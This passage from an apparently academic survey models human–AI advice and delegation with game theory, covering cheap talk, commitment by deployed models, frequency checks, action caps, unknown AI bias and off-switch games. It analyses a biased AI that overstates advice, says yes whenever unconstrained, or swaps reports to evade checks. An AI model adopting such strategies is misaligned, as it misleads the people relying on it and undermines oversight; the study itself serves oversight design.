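The AI can guarantee itself a decent score with the following rule. It draws a second string at random from the same distribution and tells her both strings without saying which is real. She considers them equally likely, so she is willing to guess 1 wherever at least one of them has a 1. For a single bit this happens with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)², or 2*p* − *p*², which is at least the midpoint of *p* and the smaller of 1 and 2*p*. Over all bits the AI gets at least (*M* + *P*)/2. Its best rule gives it at least as much, so she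 gets at most *n* + *P* − (*M* + *P*)/2. Substituting *R*₀ gives (*n* + *R*₀)/2.

If the bits are independent, she gains nothing. The AI can then treat each question separately, make every yes just believable enough, and reach the full *M*. That leaves her at most *n* + *P* − *M*, which is what she would score alone. If the bits are weakly dependent, so that every string is at least 1 − η times as likely as it would be with independent bits, she gains at most η*n* points, or half a point on ten questions when η is 0.05.

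Stronger correlation can leave her with more, because a message that persuades her to guess 1 on one question may make her less willing to guess 1 on others. Suppose there are four questions and the true string is 1100, 1010, 0110 or 0001, each with probability ¼. Alone, she scores 2.25. Each of the first three bits is 1 half the time, so the AI gets three guesses of 1 even if it is silent (assuming again that she guesses 1 when indifferent). To get a 1 on the last question, it must raise the probability of 0001 from ¼ to ½. But then at most two of the first three bits can still have a ½ probability of being 1, so the AI loses at least one guess of 1 when it gains the last. It can never get more than three, although *M* is 3.5.

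She can get the half point that the AI can't. Suppose the AI's rule is to tell her whether the string is one of 1100 and 0001 or one of 1010 and 0110. She still guesses 1 three times in either case, but her score rises to 2.75.

Yachbes and Tardos construct a case with six bits and six possible strings in which the human scores 3.1 alone and 3.9 with the AI, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. The AI gets 5 points out of an *M* of 5.8, and the missing 0.8 equals the human's gain. The best general limit therefore lies between 39/31 and 3/2, but they leave its exact value open.

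Both examples depend on the AI's goodwill, which the ratio doesn't show. In the six-bit case, silence also gives the AI 5 points, since five of the bits are 1 half the time. The AI therefore neither gains nor loses by informing her, and a small penalty for giving advice would be enough to make it silent. An AI with these aims might leave her the 39/31, but she can't count on it.

### Can a deployed model commit?

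Collina and colleagues hold that releasing a model with fixed weights is a commitment, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues deny it. Who is right depends largely on whether the doctor can know the model's rule.

*Information Bargaining* (2025) divides commitment into three steps: the sender decides on a rule, communicates it to the receiver, and then follows it when sending messages. Fixing a model's weights completes the first step. For the second, Collina and colleagues assume that the user knows each model's *conversation rule*, which specifies how the model would continue any conversation from any point. No doctor can work out this rule from a model's weights, even if the developer publishes them.

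Fixing the rule in advance changes nothing in equilibrium unless the doctor can learn it. Suppose a developer picks the rule in secret before any patient arrives. Given how doctors interpret the messages, the developer's best rule across all patients is the one that sends the best message for each patient, and an adviser who decides case by case would send the same messages. A developer who had promised a model that says yes in only 3/7 of the false cases would release one that always says yes. Doctors would expect this and ignore the model's advice. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore seem right about a doctor alone with a chat window. Collina and colleagues' assumption could hold where someone tests the model and publishes the results.

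Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples of commitment all have some outside support of this kind. American law requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling patients if they want a major journal to consider it. The nearest equivalent for a medical model would be an independent test on cases with known answers, and some assurance that doctors get the tested version with the same hidden instructions.

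A model could also explain its rule during the conversation. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), a language model trying to persuade someone describes how its information relates to the truth, and this description replaces a commitment made beforehand. But a description that the listener can't check is itself cheap talk, because an AI that always says yes would also want her to believe that it says yes in only 3/7 of the false cases.

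*Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) shows that an adviser who can't commit to a disclosure rule may do as well by committing to payments. The adviser commits to giving up a large sum whenever the human's action differs from the one the rule would have produced in that state. This requires the true state to become known eventually, and when the state is an ideal dose, that may never happen.

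An adviser that can show evidence needs less commitment than one that can only talk. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that their results still hold when the adviser can conceal what it has learned, as long as the human knows what it investigated and can verify whatever it tells her. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the adviser runs tests and chooses which outcome to disclose. The human takes this selection into account and can end up with the same beliefs as under full commitment, but only if the adviser's silence would lead her to take the action it likes least.

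### Checking how often the AI says yes

A hospital that can't inspect a model's rule can still count how often the model gives each answer. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, study an adviser who can depart from its announced rule only if each message remains as frequent as the rule implies. In the yes-or-no example, this check works as well as full commitment. The AI can say yes to at most 60% of patients. It could secretly swap which patients get a yes, but it has no reason to, because it cares only about the number of yeses.

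The check also works in the running example. Under an honest rule, reports are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the AI added 0.1 to all of them, reports below 0.1 would disappear, and the hospital would notice. The AI could swap the reports for two states a distance *d* apart without being detected, but this would raise its combined loss in those states from 2*b*² to 2*b*² + 2*d*², so it prefers to be honest. Lin and Liu prove a general version of this result for advisers who gain more from a higher action when the state is higher.

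The check fails when the adviser has the opposite interests. Lin and Liu describe a used-car dealer with 30 good cars in 100, whose buyers pay only if a car is at least as likely to be good as bad. With full commitment, the dealer would pass the 30 good cars and 30 of the bad ones. But an unsold car is worth something to the dealer only if it is good. So the dealer prefers to keep the good cars and pass 60 bad ones, which leaves the share of passes at 60%. Buyers foresee this, and Lin and Liu show that no rule can then give them useful information.

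Counting also requires many cases and a known distribution of states. If a hospital's patients are sicker than average, an honest model will recommend the drug more often there, and the count alone can't distinguish this from a model that has become biased towards it.

### A rule that holds only some of the time

Hidden instructions or an unannounced update may override a published rule in some cases and leave it in force in others. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, model an adviser whose announced rule produces the message with some probability. Otherwise the adviser sends whatever message it likes, and the human can't tell which of the two happened.

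In the yes-or-no example, the AI always says yes when its rule doesn't hold. It can make up for this by announcing a stricter rule. If the rule holds 80% of the time, the AI announces that it will say yes in only 2/7 of the false cases, so that it again says yes in 3/7 of them overall. This works as long as the rule holds at least 4/7 of the time. At exactly 4/7, the AI has to announce a completely honest rule. Below that, a yes is never believable enough, and the AI's success rate drops from 60% to zero. The doctor is right 70% of the time no matter how often the rule holds.

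With more than two actions, she can benefit from the AI's weaker position. Lipnowski and colleagues give the example of a head of state who commissions a central bank report to attract investment from a firm, which can invest a lot, a little or nothing. If the bank is fully independent, the leader chooses a vague report, and the firm's expected profit is ¼, the same as with no report. If the leader can interfere a third of the time, only a fully revealing report will persuade the firm to invest a lot, and its expected profit rises to ⅓. With any more interference, even that report won't persuade the firm to invest a lot, and its expected profit falls back to ¼.

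For the running example, Lipnowski and colleagues cite Min (2021), who showed that when the bias is constant, a rule that holds with some positive probability can leave both the adviser and the human strictly better off than no rule.

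## When the AI decides within limits the human sets

When an AI commits to a rule for its messages, the human still chooses the action. Under *delegation*, she instead lets the AI choose, either freely or from a set she fixes in advance, and commits to accepting its choice. The AI then has no reason to overstate anything, because it no longer needs to influence her.

In the running example, an AI with full discretion takes the action *s* + *b* in every state. The calculations below allow actions above 1, so it can do this even in the highest states. The action always misses the human's ideal by *b*, so her loss is *b*².

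### Full discretion against advice

With *N* intervals, her loss when she relies on advice is 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3. Advice is informative only if *N* is at least 2, and then the second term alone is at least *b*², her loss with full discretion. So full discretion is better for her than any informative advice. At a bias of 0.1, she loses 0.010 with full discretion and 0.031 with the best advice.

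Once the bias *b* reaches 1/4, advice is worthless, and the alternative to full discretion is for her to act alone, at a loss of 1/12. Full discretion has a loss of *b*², so it is still better until *b* reaches about 0.289. This is also the size of her typical error when she acts alone, so she should prefer full discretion to acting alone if the AI's bias is smaller than that error. Both this limit and the one for advice halve if the range of possible doses is half as wide.

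In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) found this pattern in a more general model. A principal does better by letting a better-informed agent decide than by asking the agent for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

Dessein shows that keeping a veto when delegating usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. The running example suggests why. Let *b* be 0.1, and let the dose be ½ whenever she rejects the AI's choice. In state 0.55 the AI wants 0.65. If it proposes 0.65, she infers the state and rejects the proposal, because ½ is closer to 0.55. The veto therefore gives the AI a reason to overstate again. The AI would do better to propose 0.71, which she would take as a sign of state 0.61 and accept.

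### Deriving the best cap

A *cap* is an upper limit *c* on the actions the AI may choose. The AI takes *s* + *b* as long as this is no higher than *c*, which means in states up to *c* − *b*. In all higher states it takes *c*. The human's loss is *b*² in the lower states and (*c* − *s*)² in the higher ones, and over the whole range this gives

expected loss = (*c* − *b*)*b*² + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³]/3.

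If she raises the cap slightly, the loss changes at the rate *b*² − (1 − *c*)². The rate is zero when 1 − *c* equals *b*, so the best cap is

*c* = 1 − *b*,

and substituting this into the formula gives a loss of

*b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

The AI reaches this cap when the state is between 1 − 2*b* and 1. The average of those states is 1 − *b*, the cap itself, so the AI takes the action the human would have chosen if she knew only that the state was in that range. In lower states, the AI's action is the state plus *b*.

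| Bias *b* | Loss with best advice | Loss with full discretion | Best cap | Loss with best cap | Share of possible reduction with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.013 | 0.0016 | 0.96 | 0.0015 | 98% |
| 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.90 | 0.0087 | 90% |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.80 | 0.029 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.75 | 0.042 | 50% |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.70 | 0.054 | 35% |
| 0.40 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.60 | 0.075 | 10% |
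| 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0% |

At a bias of 0.3, she can't believe anything the AI tells her, and letting it choose any dose is worse than acting alone. But if she caps the dose at 0.7, her loss is about a third lower than if she acted alone. In states up to 0.4, the AI picks its ideal dose, which is 0.3 too high but still varies with the patient's needs. In higher states, it gives 0.7. A cap keeps helping until *b* = 1/2, twice the bias at which advice becomes worthless. The best cap is then 1/2, and the AI gives that dose in every state, so she might as well set the dose herself.

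When the bias is small, the cap adds little to full discretion. At a bias of 0.1, full discretion achieves 88% of the possible reduction, and the cap raises this to 90%.

The comparison at a bias of 0.3 depends partly on allowing doses above 1. If the dose physically cannot exceed 1, giving the AI full discretion produces a loss of *b*² − (2/3)*b*³. At a bias of 0.3 the loss is 0.072, which is lower than when the human acts alone, and full discretion remains better up to a bias of about 0.33. The cap of 0.7 still does better, with a loss of 0.054.

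### Why an upper limit and not some other set

The human could also forbid doses in the middle of the range or allow only a short list. Advice already works like such a list. In the best equilibrium at a bias of 0.1, the AI's two messages lead to doses of 0.15 and 0.65, so the AI in effect picks one of the two. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, call this *menu delegation*. With cheap talk, every dose on the menu has to be the human's best response to the message, but if she can commit, she can choose the menu freely.

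In the running example, gaps in the menu only hurt her. Suppose she forbids doses between 0.4 and 0.6. An AI whose ideal dose falls in the gap chooses the nearer edge instead, which is lower in some states and higher in others. Since all states are equally likely, these shifts average to zero, so they add error without correcting the bias. Her average loss in those states rises from 0.010 to 0.013.

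In *On the Theory of Delegation*, Holmström posed the general problem of finding the best set. As Alonso and Matouschek recount, he proved that a best set exists but did not work out what it looks like, and Melumad and Shibano worked it out in 1991 for equally likely states and particular preferences. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gave general conditions under which the best set is an interval. These conditions hold when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

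If only a few states are possible, a list with gaps can be much better than a cap. Suppose two kinds of patient are equally common, with ideal doses of 0 and 0.15, and the bias is again 0.1. The doctor's loss is 0.0056 if she acts alone, 0.010 if she gives the AI full discretion, and 0.005 under the best cap. If she allows only the doses 0.025 and 0.175, her loss drops to 0.0006. For patients of the first kind, the AI's preferred dose is 0.1, exactly halfway between the two permitted doses, so it is willing to choose the lower one. For the others, its preferred dose is 0.25, so it chooses 0.175.

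Both of the AI's choices are compromises between its ideal dose and the doctor's. Anesi and Seidmann (2011) find in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* that under the best list of permitted actions, the AI never gets its ideal action, and in low enough states it takes an action strictly between its ideal and the human's. The advantage of a plain cap therefore depends on the state varying smoothly.

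### Keeping the promise not to interfere

Under delegation, the human has to accept some choices that she knows are wrong. If the bias is 0.1 and the AI picks 0.5, she can infer that the state is 0.4, and she would like to lower the dose. If the AI expects her to do so, its choice becomes cheap talk again. She has no reason to change the dose when the AI picks the cap, because the cap is already her best guess for the states in which the AI picks it.

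In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek study a principal who can't bind herself to keep her promises but has a reputation to lose. She meets a series of agents, each once, and every agent sees how she treated the earlier ones. If she ever overrules a choice she had promised to accept, all later agents expect her to overrule them too, and from then on she does only as well as she would under cheap talk.

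In the running example with a bias of 0.1, overruling the AI reduces her loss by 0.010 once, then increases it by 0.022 in every later case, the difference between advice and the cap. She does better by keeping the promise if each case matters to her at least 31% as much as the one before it. At a bias of 0.3, overruling reduces her loss by 0.090 once and increases it by only 0.029 in each later case, so the threshold rises to 75%. The promise is harder to keep at the larger bias, where advice is useless and she most needs the cap.

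Alonso and Matouschek find that complete delegation is never optimal in this setting. When biases are small, *threshold delegation* is best for almost all distributions. Under this arrangement, the principal approves every recommendation up to a limit and sets the action herself beyond it. The published version, *Relational delegation* (2007), adds that irrevocably handing over the decision can be optimal only if her power to commit is weak enough.

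With software, the settings can enforce the cap, and a system that sets the dose without waiting for approval gives her no chance to interfere. But a model with fixed weights may have no record of how she treated its earlier choices. If it has none, she could subtract 0.1 from every dose it proposes and get the first best until its developer trained a new version on the results.

The human may not be the only one who sets limits. The vendor of a commercial model also restricts what the model will recommend, and Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that the organisations using it can't widen those limits.

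### An AI whose bias she does not know

She has to know the AI's bias to set the best cap. If she believes the bias is 0.1 when it is really 0.3, she sets the cap at 0.9 and loses 0.063, compared with 0.054 under the best cap. If she believes it is 0.3 when it is really 0.1, she sets the cap at 0.7 and loses 0.015, which is more than the 0.010 she would have lost with no cap.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, work out what the human should do if she knows only how likely each bias is. If she gives the AI full discretion, her expected loss is the average of *b*², which equals the squared mean bias plus the variance of the bias. If the bias is certain to be 0.1, her expected loss is 0.010. If it is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, the mean is still 0.1, but her expected loss doubles to 0.020.

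The best cap follows from the same steps as before, with *b*² replaced by its average:

*c* = 1 − √(mean bias² + variance).

Her loss is then

*m* − (2/3)*m*^(3/2) − (2/3) × average of *b*³,

where *m* is the squared mean plus the variance. The formulas require that no possible bias is above the cap, and the examples here also assume that none is negative. When the bias is 0 or 0.2, the best cap is 0.86 and the loss is 0.0154.

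If the human knew how biased the AI was, she would set no limit on the unbiased AI and limit the more biased one to 0.8, and her average loss would fall to 0.0147. She can't reliably find out by asking, because the more biased AI gains the most from a loose limit and can claim to be unbiased. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a single cap for every AI does at least as well as any menu of permissions from which the AI chooses according to its bias.

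A cap also changes how uncertainty about the AI's bias affects her. Under full discretion, an AI whose bias is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.55 is worse for her than one whose bias is known to be 0.4, with a loss of 0.183 against 0.160. With the best cap for each, the AI with the uncertain bias is better for her, with a loss of 0.070 against 0.075. Its best cap is 0.57. If its bias turns out to be 0.25, it makes good use of its discretion, and her loss is 0.051. If its bias turns out to be 0.55, the cap holds it to nearly the same dose for everyone, and her loss is 0.088, only slightly more than if she had acted alone.

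More generally, Bergemann and colleagues find that when uncertainty about the bias is symmetric, a little more variance reduces her loss if the best cap is lower than twice the mean bias. When the variance is small, this condition holds for a mean bias above 1/3. With a smaller mean, more uncertainty hurts her, as in the example where the bias is 0 or 0.2.

Bergemann and colleagues call low variance *interpretability*, and they conclude that greater interpretability can increase the loss. This is true when comparing two AIs with the same mean bias, but it is not a reason to avoid inspecting an AI one already has. If the doctor could find out whether her AI's bias is 0.25 or 0.55, she would set the cap at 0.75 if it were 0.25 and act without the AI if it were 0.55. Her average loss would fall from 0.070 to 0.063.

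The cap also affects which training method the designer chooses. In one of the paper's numerical examples, methods that reduce the average bias make the remaining bias harder to predict. A designer who plans to give the AI full discretion chooses a method with a mean bias of about 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.11. If the designer plans to use the best cap, the choice shifts to a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20, because the cap limits the damage from the worst outcomes.

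### When she cannot say how likely each state is

The best cap also depends on all states being equally likely. A hospital starting to treat a new group of patients may have no idea how often each dose will be right. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that in such cases the human judges a rule by its expected loss in the worst state.

By this standard, no fixed set of permitted actions can guarantee a loss below *b*² if the bias is at most ½. With a larger bias, the human's best fixed rule is to set the action at ½ herself, and she then loses at most 1/4. Full discretion and a cap of 1 − *b* both guarantee a loss of at most *b*². When the AI's preferred action is below the cap, its action is too high by *b*. When the cap binds, the action is off by at most *b*, and in state 1 it is too low by exactly that amount. So the human risks no more in the worst state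 with this cap than with full discretion, and she gains if the states turn out to be evenly spread.

The human can do better by choosing the permitted set at random. In an example by He and colleagues, the bias is ½ and the best fixed rule has a worst-case loss of 1/4. With probability 1/3 she allows only the action ¼, and with probability 2/3 she allows anything from ½ to 1. In state 0 the loss is 1/16 under the first set and 1/4 under the second, so the expected loss is 3/16. In state 1 the losses are 9/16 and 0, and the expected loss is again 3/16. No state has a higher expected loss, because the two sets perform badly in different states.

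The best random rule always permits one low default action, *b*(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/*b*)), where *b* is the AI's bias. It always forbids a range of actions just above the default, and beyond this gap it sometimes permits an interval with random endpoints. With a bias of ½, the default is 0.41 and the gap extends to 0.59. In state 0 the AI wants ½, halfway between the two, so it stays with the default. It would take actions just above 0.41 if they were permitted. In high enough states, it prefers to cross the gap whenever it is allowed to.

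The worst-case loss is the square of the default, or 0.166. A random cap alone can't achieve this, because an interval that contains both the default and the higher actions also contains every action between them. But random caps are useful in a variant where the bias changes with the state and is small in low states. The original rule is still best if the human knows only an upper limit on the bias, even if the bias depends on the state in an unknown way.

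The gain from randomising depends heavily on the bias. At a bias of 0.3, the best random rule reduces the worst-case loss from 0.090 to 0.081, but at 0.1 the reduction is only about 0.01 per cent. A doctor would also find it hard to explain to a patient why a lottery decided which doses were available. For small biases, a fixed cap gives her nearly the same protection without that difficulty.

### One kind of decision or all of them

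Setting a dose is one kind of decision, and the human knows roughly how the AI's aims differ from hers. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines what it would take to hand over every decision. In its model, the human is uncertain about the world and about the AI's beliefs and aims, and both maximise expected utility.

If the human and the AI share the same aims, the human should delegate every decision only if she fully trusts the AI's expectations. This means that whenever she learns that the AI expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she expects at least that amount too. Herrmann and colleagues take this result from Dorst and colleagues (2021) and extend it to differing aims.

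The theorem assumes that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and aims and that the range of possible decisions is rich enough. Under these assumptions, the human does at least as well by delegating every decision as by deciding herself if and only if the AI meets one condition. Whenever she would prefer one act to another after learning exactly what the AI believes and wants, the AI must prefer the same act. It follows that if the AI considers one event more likely than another, she must consider it at least as likely as the other once she knows what the AI believes and wants.

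Even a tiny bias fails this test. Suppose *b* is 0.01 and the AI must choose between two dosing policies that differ only for patients whose ideal dose is between 0.40 and 0.41. One policy gives them 0.40, which is closer to what they need, and the other gives them 0.42. The AI's ideal dose for these patients is between 0.41 and 0.42, so it picks the wrong policy whenever the difference matters. She would make this decision better without the AI, even though her loss from giving it full discretion over doses in general would be only 0.0001. The theorem is strict because it covers every possible decision, including those that matter only where she and the AI disagree.

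Much less agreement is enough for a limited kind of decision. Herrmann and colleagues describe a bet that costs *x* and pays 1 if it rains. The human puts the probability of rain at 50%. The AI has the same aims and will assign either 60% or 40%, but she considers it so underconfident that she is sure of rain if the AI assigns 60% and sure of no rain if it assigns 40%.

Delegating this bet never hurts her, whatever the price. At a price of 0.55, she would decline the bet, while the AI accepts it exactly when it is going to rain. At 0.30 both would accept and at 0.90 both would decline, so it makes no difference who decides. But if she knew that the AI assigned 60% to rain, she would pay 0.90, and the AI still would not. An honest report of the AI's probability would therefore be worth more to her than delegation.

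The disagreement in this example is only about beliefs. Another example by Herrmann and colleagues shows how differing aims can outweigh the benefit of better information. A box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice can open it and take the contents, or leave it closed and get nothing. On her own she always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob learns one of the two values that are not in the box, but he values the contents either 4 higher or 3 lower than she does, with equal probability. If he decides, he sometimes opens the box when she would be better off leaving it closed and sometimes leaves it closed when it contains 8, so she gets 1.92 on average. If he shared her aims, his information would raise her average to 2.33.

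To decide whether to delegate, she therefore has to know which problems are likely to come up. An AI can also change those problems, because it may have options that she lacks. Herrmann and colleagues call this its *reach*. In their example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims, but Alice has access to three boxes, while Bob has access to the same three and two more. Both open a box if its expected value is not negative. On average, Alice's three boxes are worth 2, 0 and −1.67, and Bob's two extra boxes are worth 2.5 and 5.

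Herrmann and colleagues score Alice and Bob by their losses from errors minus their gains from correct decisions, so a lower score is better. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob −1.57. In plain payoffs, Alice gets 0.67 per box and Bob 1.90, so she would still gain from delegating if he kept less than 1.23 per box for himself. She can gain even when the AI tries to do as badly for her as it can, as long as its worst option for her is better than the best she could do herself.

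An AI's wider range of options can just as easily be a reason not to delegate, since some of them may be much worse than any the human has. For an AI with a bias of 0.3, the doses above 1 are such options, and giving it full discretion is better than acting alone only if those doses are ruled out.

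## How the gains depend on what each side knows

So far in the running example, the human knows only that the state lies between 0 and 1, and the AI knows its exact value. A doctor usually knows much more before she consults a model, and the model may know some of it too. She may also know things the model can't learn, such as how much pain her patient would put up with to stay alert.

### The most an AI can add

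Amin and colleagues define the value of information as the largest reduction in expected loss that it allows, compared with the best decision made without any information. Let *v*(*H*) be the value of what the human knows and *v*(*A*, *H*) the value of what she and the AI know together. The most the AI can add is then

*v*(*A* | *H*) = *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*H*).

This is the difference between acting alone and the first best. No arrangement can gain her more, unless the AI also has options that she lacks. The formula uses only her own losses, so the AI's aims affect how much of this maximum she gets but not the maximum itself.

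The formula also leaves out how well the AI would do by itself. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 patients have a certain disease. The doctor's examination flags 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. The AI does equally well using different evidence. Each of them flags 70 sick patients and 999 healthy ones, so a patient flagged by one of them has only a 6.5% chance of having the disease. But 49 sick patients and about 10 healthy ones get both flags, and their chance is 83%. If treating a sick patient gains one point and treating a healthy one loses one, neither flag is worth anything alone, because acting on it would lose points, but the two together are worth about 39 points. Economists call such pieces of information *complements*.

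In the opposite case, the AI's information is redundant because the AI reads the same X-ray as a specialist. It could help a layperson a lot, but it adds almost nothing to what the specialist has already seen.

Most cases probably lie in between. Amin and colleagues model the evidence as a large pool of small, independent clues. The human and the AI each see some of the clues and average them. The *overlap* is the share of the AI's clues that the human has also seen. Suppose again that the state has variance 1 and the error in the doctor's reading has variance 1, so her loss without the AI is 0.5. Suppose also that the AI's reading is as accurate as hers. She can reduce her loss to 0.33 with no overlap and to 0.43 with an overlap of one half, but she can't reduce it at all with complete overlap. The AI would get the same score in all three cases if it were tested by itself.

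Some of this value is lost because the AI reports a single figure that mixes clues she has seen with clues she hasn't. If the AI reported the average of the new clues separately, her loss would fall to 0.40 at an overlap of one half. Amin and colleagues recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss, which has a similar effect.

A better model does not necessarily have a smaller overlap. If it draws more clues from the same pool, the proportion of familiar to new ones stays roughly the same. The overlap changes when the pool does, for example when the model gets access to a new kind of scan. The overlap also determines the risk for people who mistake shared evidence for independent evidence. If it is below one half, even a weak AI helps them. At 75%, an AI as accurate as the doctor's own reading makes her decisions no better or worse, and a less accurate one makes them worse.

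Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, estimate the ceiling from records of past decisions. They train one statistical model to predict the state from the human's decisions alone and another to predict it from her decisions and the AI's output. They then compare the payoffs from acting on each prediction. In their example, a person loses 100 points if she gets caught in the rain without an umbrella and 50 if she carries one on a dry day, so she should take it when the probability of rain is above one third. If it rains on half the days when she takes her umbrella and on a fifth of the days when she leaves it at home, a forecast adds value only when it moves the probability of rain across one third.

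This method measures what her decisions reveal, which may be less than she knows. If a doctor has a test result and ignores it, an AI that repeats the result counts as adding information. In an online experiment, Guo and colleagues found that people's results improved more when the prediction model had more information that their own decisions didn't already reflect. The ceiling can therefore help in choosing a model, at least when the model has no aim of its own.

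### What a biased AI leaves of the ceiling

Now suppose both sides know that the state lies in an interval of width *L*, perhaps because the patient's weight and kidney function rule out all other doses. Every state in the interval is equally likely, and the AI again knows the exact state and has a bias of 0.1. The table shows the human's loss under each arrangement. Her gain can't exceed her loss from acting alone, because the first best has no loss.

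| Width *L* | Acting alone | Best advice | Full discretion | Best cap | Share of ceiling achieved with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.0073 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 0.0052 | 0.0052 | 0.010 | 0.0047 | 10% |

These numbers need no new theory. If the interval itself serves as the unit of length, the state again runs from 0 to 1, and the bias becomes *b*/*L*. Losses are squared distances, so converting them back to the original units means multiplying by *L*²:

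loss with bias *b* and width *L* = *L*² × loss with bias *b*/*L* and width 1.

With a width of 0.5, for example, a bias of 0.1 is equivalent to a bias of 0.2 in the original example. The loss with advice was 0.061 in that case, so here it is a quarter of that, about 0.015.

What the human already knows reduces the AI's usefulness in two ways. It lowers the ceiling, which is proportional to *L*², and it makes the same bias larger relative to what she still doesn't know, so she gets a smaller share of the ceiling. A cap helps only if *b* is below *L*/2, so this limit shrinks with the width, as do the limits for advice and full discretion.

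Whether a bias of 0.1 is small enough therefore depends on what the user already knows. A newcomer who knows only that the right dose lies between 0 and 1 reduces her loss by 0.075 if she uses the AI with the best cap. A specialist who has narrowed the range to 0.25 reduces her loss by only 0.0005. She also shouldn't believe anything the AI tells her about where in that range the right dose lies. If her hospital required her to accept whatever dose the AI chose, her loss would nearly double, while the same rule would remove most of the newcomer's loss.

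### When only the human knows what she wants

The doctor may also have information about the goal itself. Let the ideal dose be *s* + *t*, where *t* reflects how this patient weighs relief against side effects. Only the doctor knows *t*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width *W* centred on zero. The AI wants a dose of *s* + *t* + *b* but sees only *s*, which again ranges from 0 to 1.

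If the AI only advises, *t* makes no difference to her loss. She estimates *s* from the message and adds *t* herself. Because *t* is also part of what the AI wants, it cancels out of the AI's calculation and leaves its incentives as they were. With a bias of 0.1, her loss is still 0.031. If she lets the AI choose the dose without telling it anything, it can only set *s* + *b*, and her loss is

*b*² + *W*²/12.

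When *W* is 0.5, this is also 0.031. If her private information covers a wider range than that, she does better to keep the decision and ask for advice. In the original example, full discretion was better than any informative advice only because the human had no private information that the decision required.

If there were no bias, she would still lose *W*²/12 by giving the AI full discretion without telling it *t*. But she could avoid that loss by telling it, since it would have no reason to doubt her. When both sides want the same thing, their separate knowledge causes losses only if they can't tell each other everything or if one of them doesn't take in what the other conveys.

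Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study the case in which a human and an AI can't tell each other everything they know. The AI has a plan and can carry it out, drop it or ask the human, who then approves or refuses. Both get the same payoff. In one example, the plan is to run code on the human's computer. The human knows whether her operating system is the old or the new version, and the AI knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code gives both a payoff of 0.

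| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If she and the AI could pool what they know, they would run the code only when it matched the system, for an average payoff of 2. If the AI always asks and can say nothing else, she approves only on the new system, and the average is 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, even though the AI sometimes runs old code on a new system. The average rises because she now knows that any code she is asked to approve is new.

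Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can make the decision alone without any loss. If one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can likewise decide alone without loss. In other cases, always deferring to the human can make both the human and the AI worse off.

They also show that giving either side more information never lowers the payoff from the best pair of rules, though it may change how often the AI should ask. In a variant of the example, the human knows only the first digit of her system's version number, and the AI should always ask. Once she knows the full number, the AI should ask about only one of the two kinds of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. How often the AI asks is therefore a poor sign of how well the two are working together.

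This result requires each side to know the other's rule and to draw the right conclusions from it. Garber and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of rules is *NP-hard*, meaning no known method is fast for every large case. They therefore also consider a human who ignores what a request reveals. Giving her more information can lower the payoff. For example, an AI may ask a doctor about a treatment only because it has seen a sign that the treatment would fail. If the doctor learns that her patient belongs to a group that usually benefits, she may approve the treatment without considering why the AI asked.

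### When a warning does not count as evidence

A human who ignores what a request reveals can also stop the AI from asking at all. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show whether the shelf is sound, which the operator can't see from the floor. Only she knows how much she minds damage and values speed. The robot and the operator receive the same payoff. For an operator who minds damage, a fast grab is worth 430 points on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. Unsound shelves make up 30% of cases, so approving every grab is worth 49 points on average.

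Each request subtracts 100 points. If the operator doesn't treat a request as evidence about the shelf, she approves it for the 49 points. A robot that knows the shelf is unsound then expects a request to lose points and change nothing, so it doesn't ask, and the stack falls. If both understood that the robot asks only about unsound shelves, she would stop the grab. Tong calculates that this would gain them an average of 96 points per proposal, even if the robot saw only a 50% chance that the operator minds damage. Asking would be worthwhile as long as that chance was above 12%, however rare unsound shelves were.

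The failure occurs only if fewer than about 34% of shelves are unsound. Above that, the operator would stop the grab whenever the robot asked, even if she didn't treat the request as evidence. So she is more likely to disregard a warning about an unsafe proposal when the robot's proposals are usually safe.

Tong assumes that the operator reads requests this way, rather than deriving this from her incentives. Since she and the robot share a payoff, the robot would have no reason to spend 100 points asking about a sound shelf, and an operator who thought about this would take the request seriously. The assumption fits better where people are used to systems that constantly ask for confirmation.

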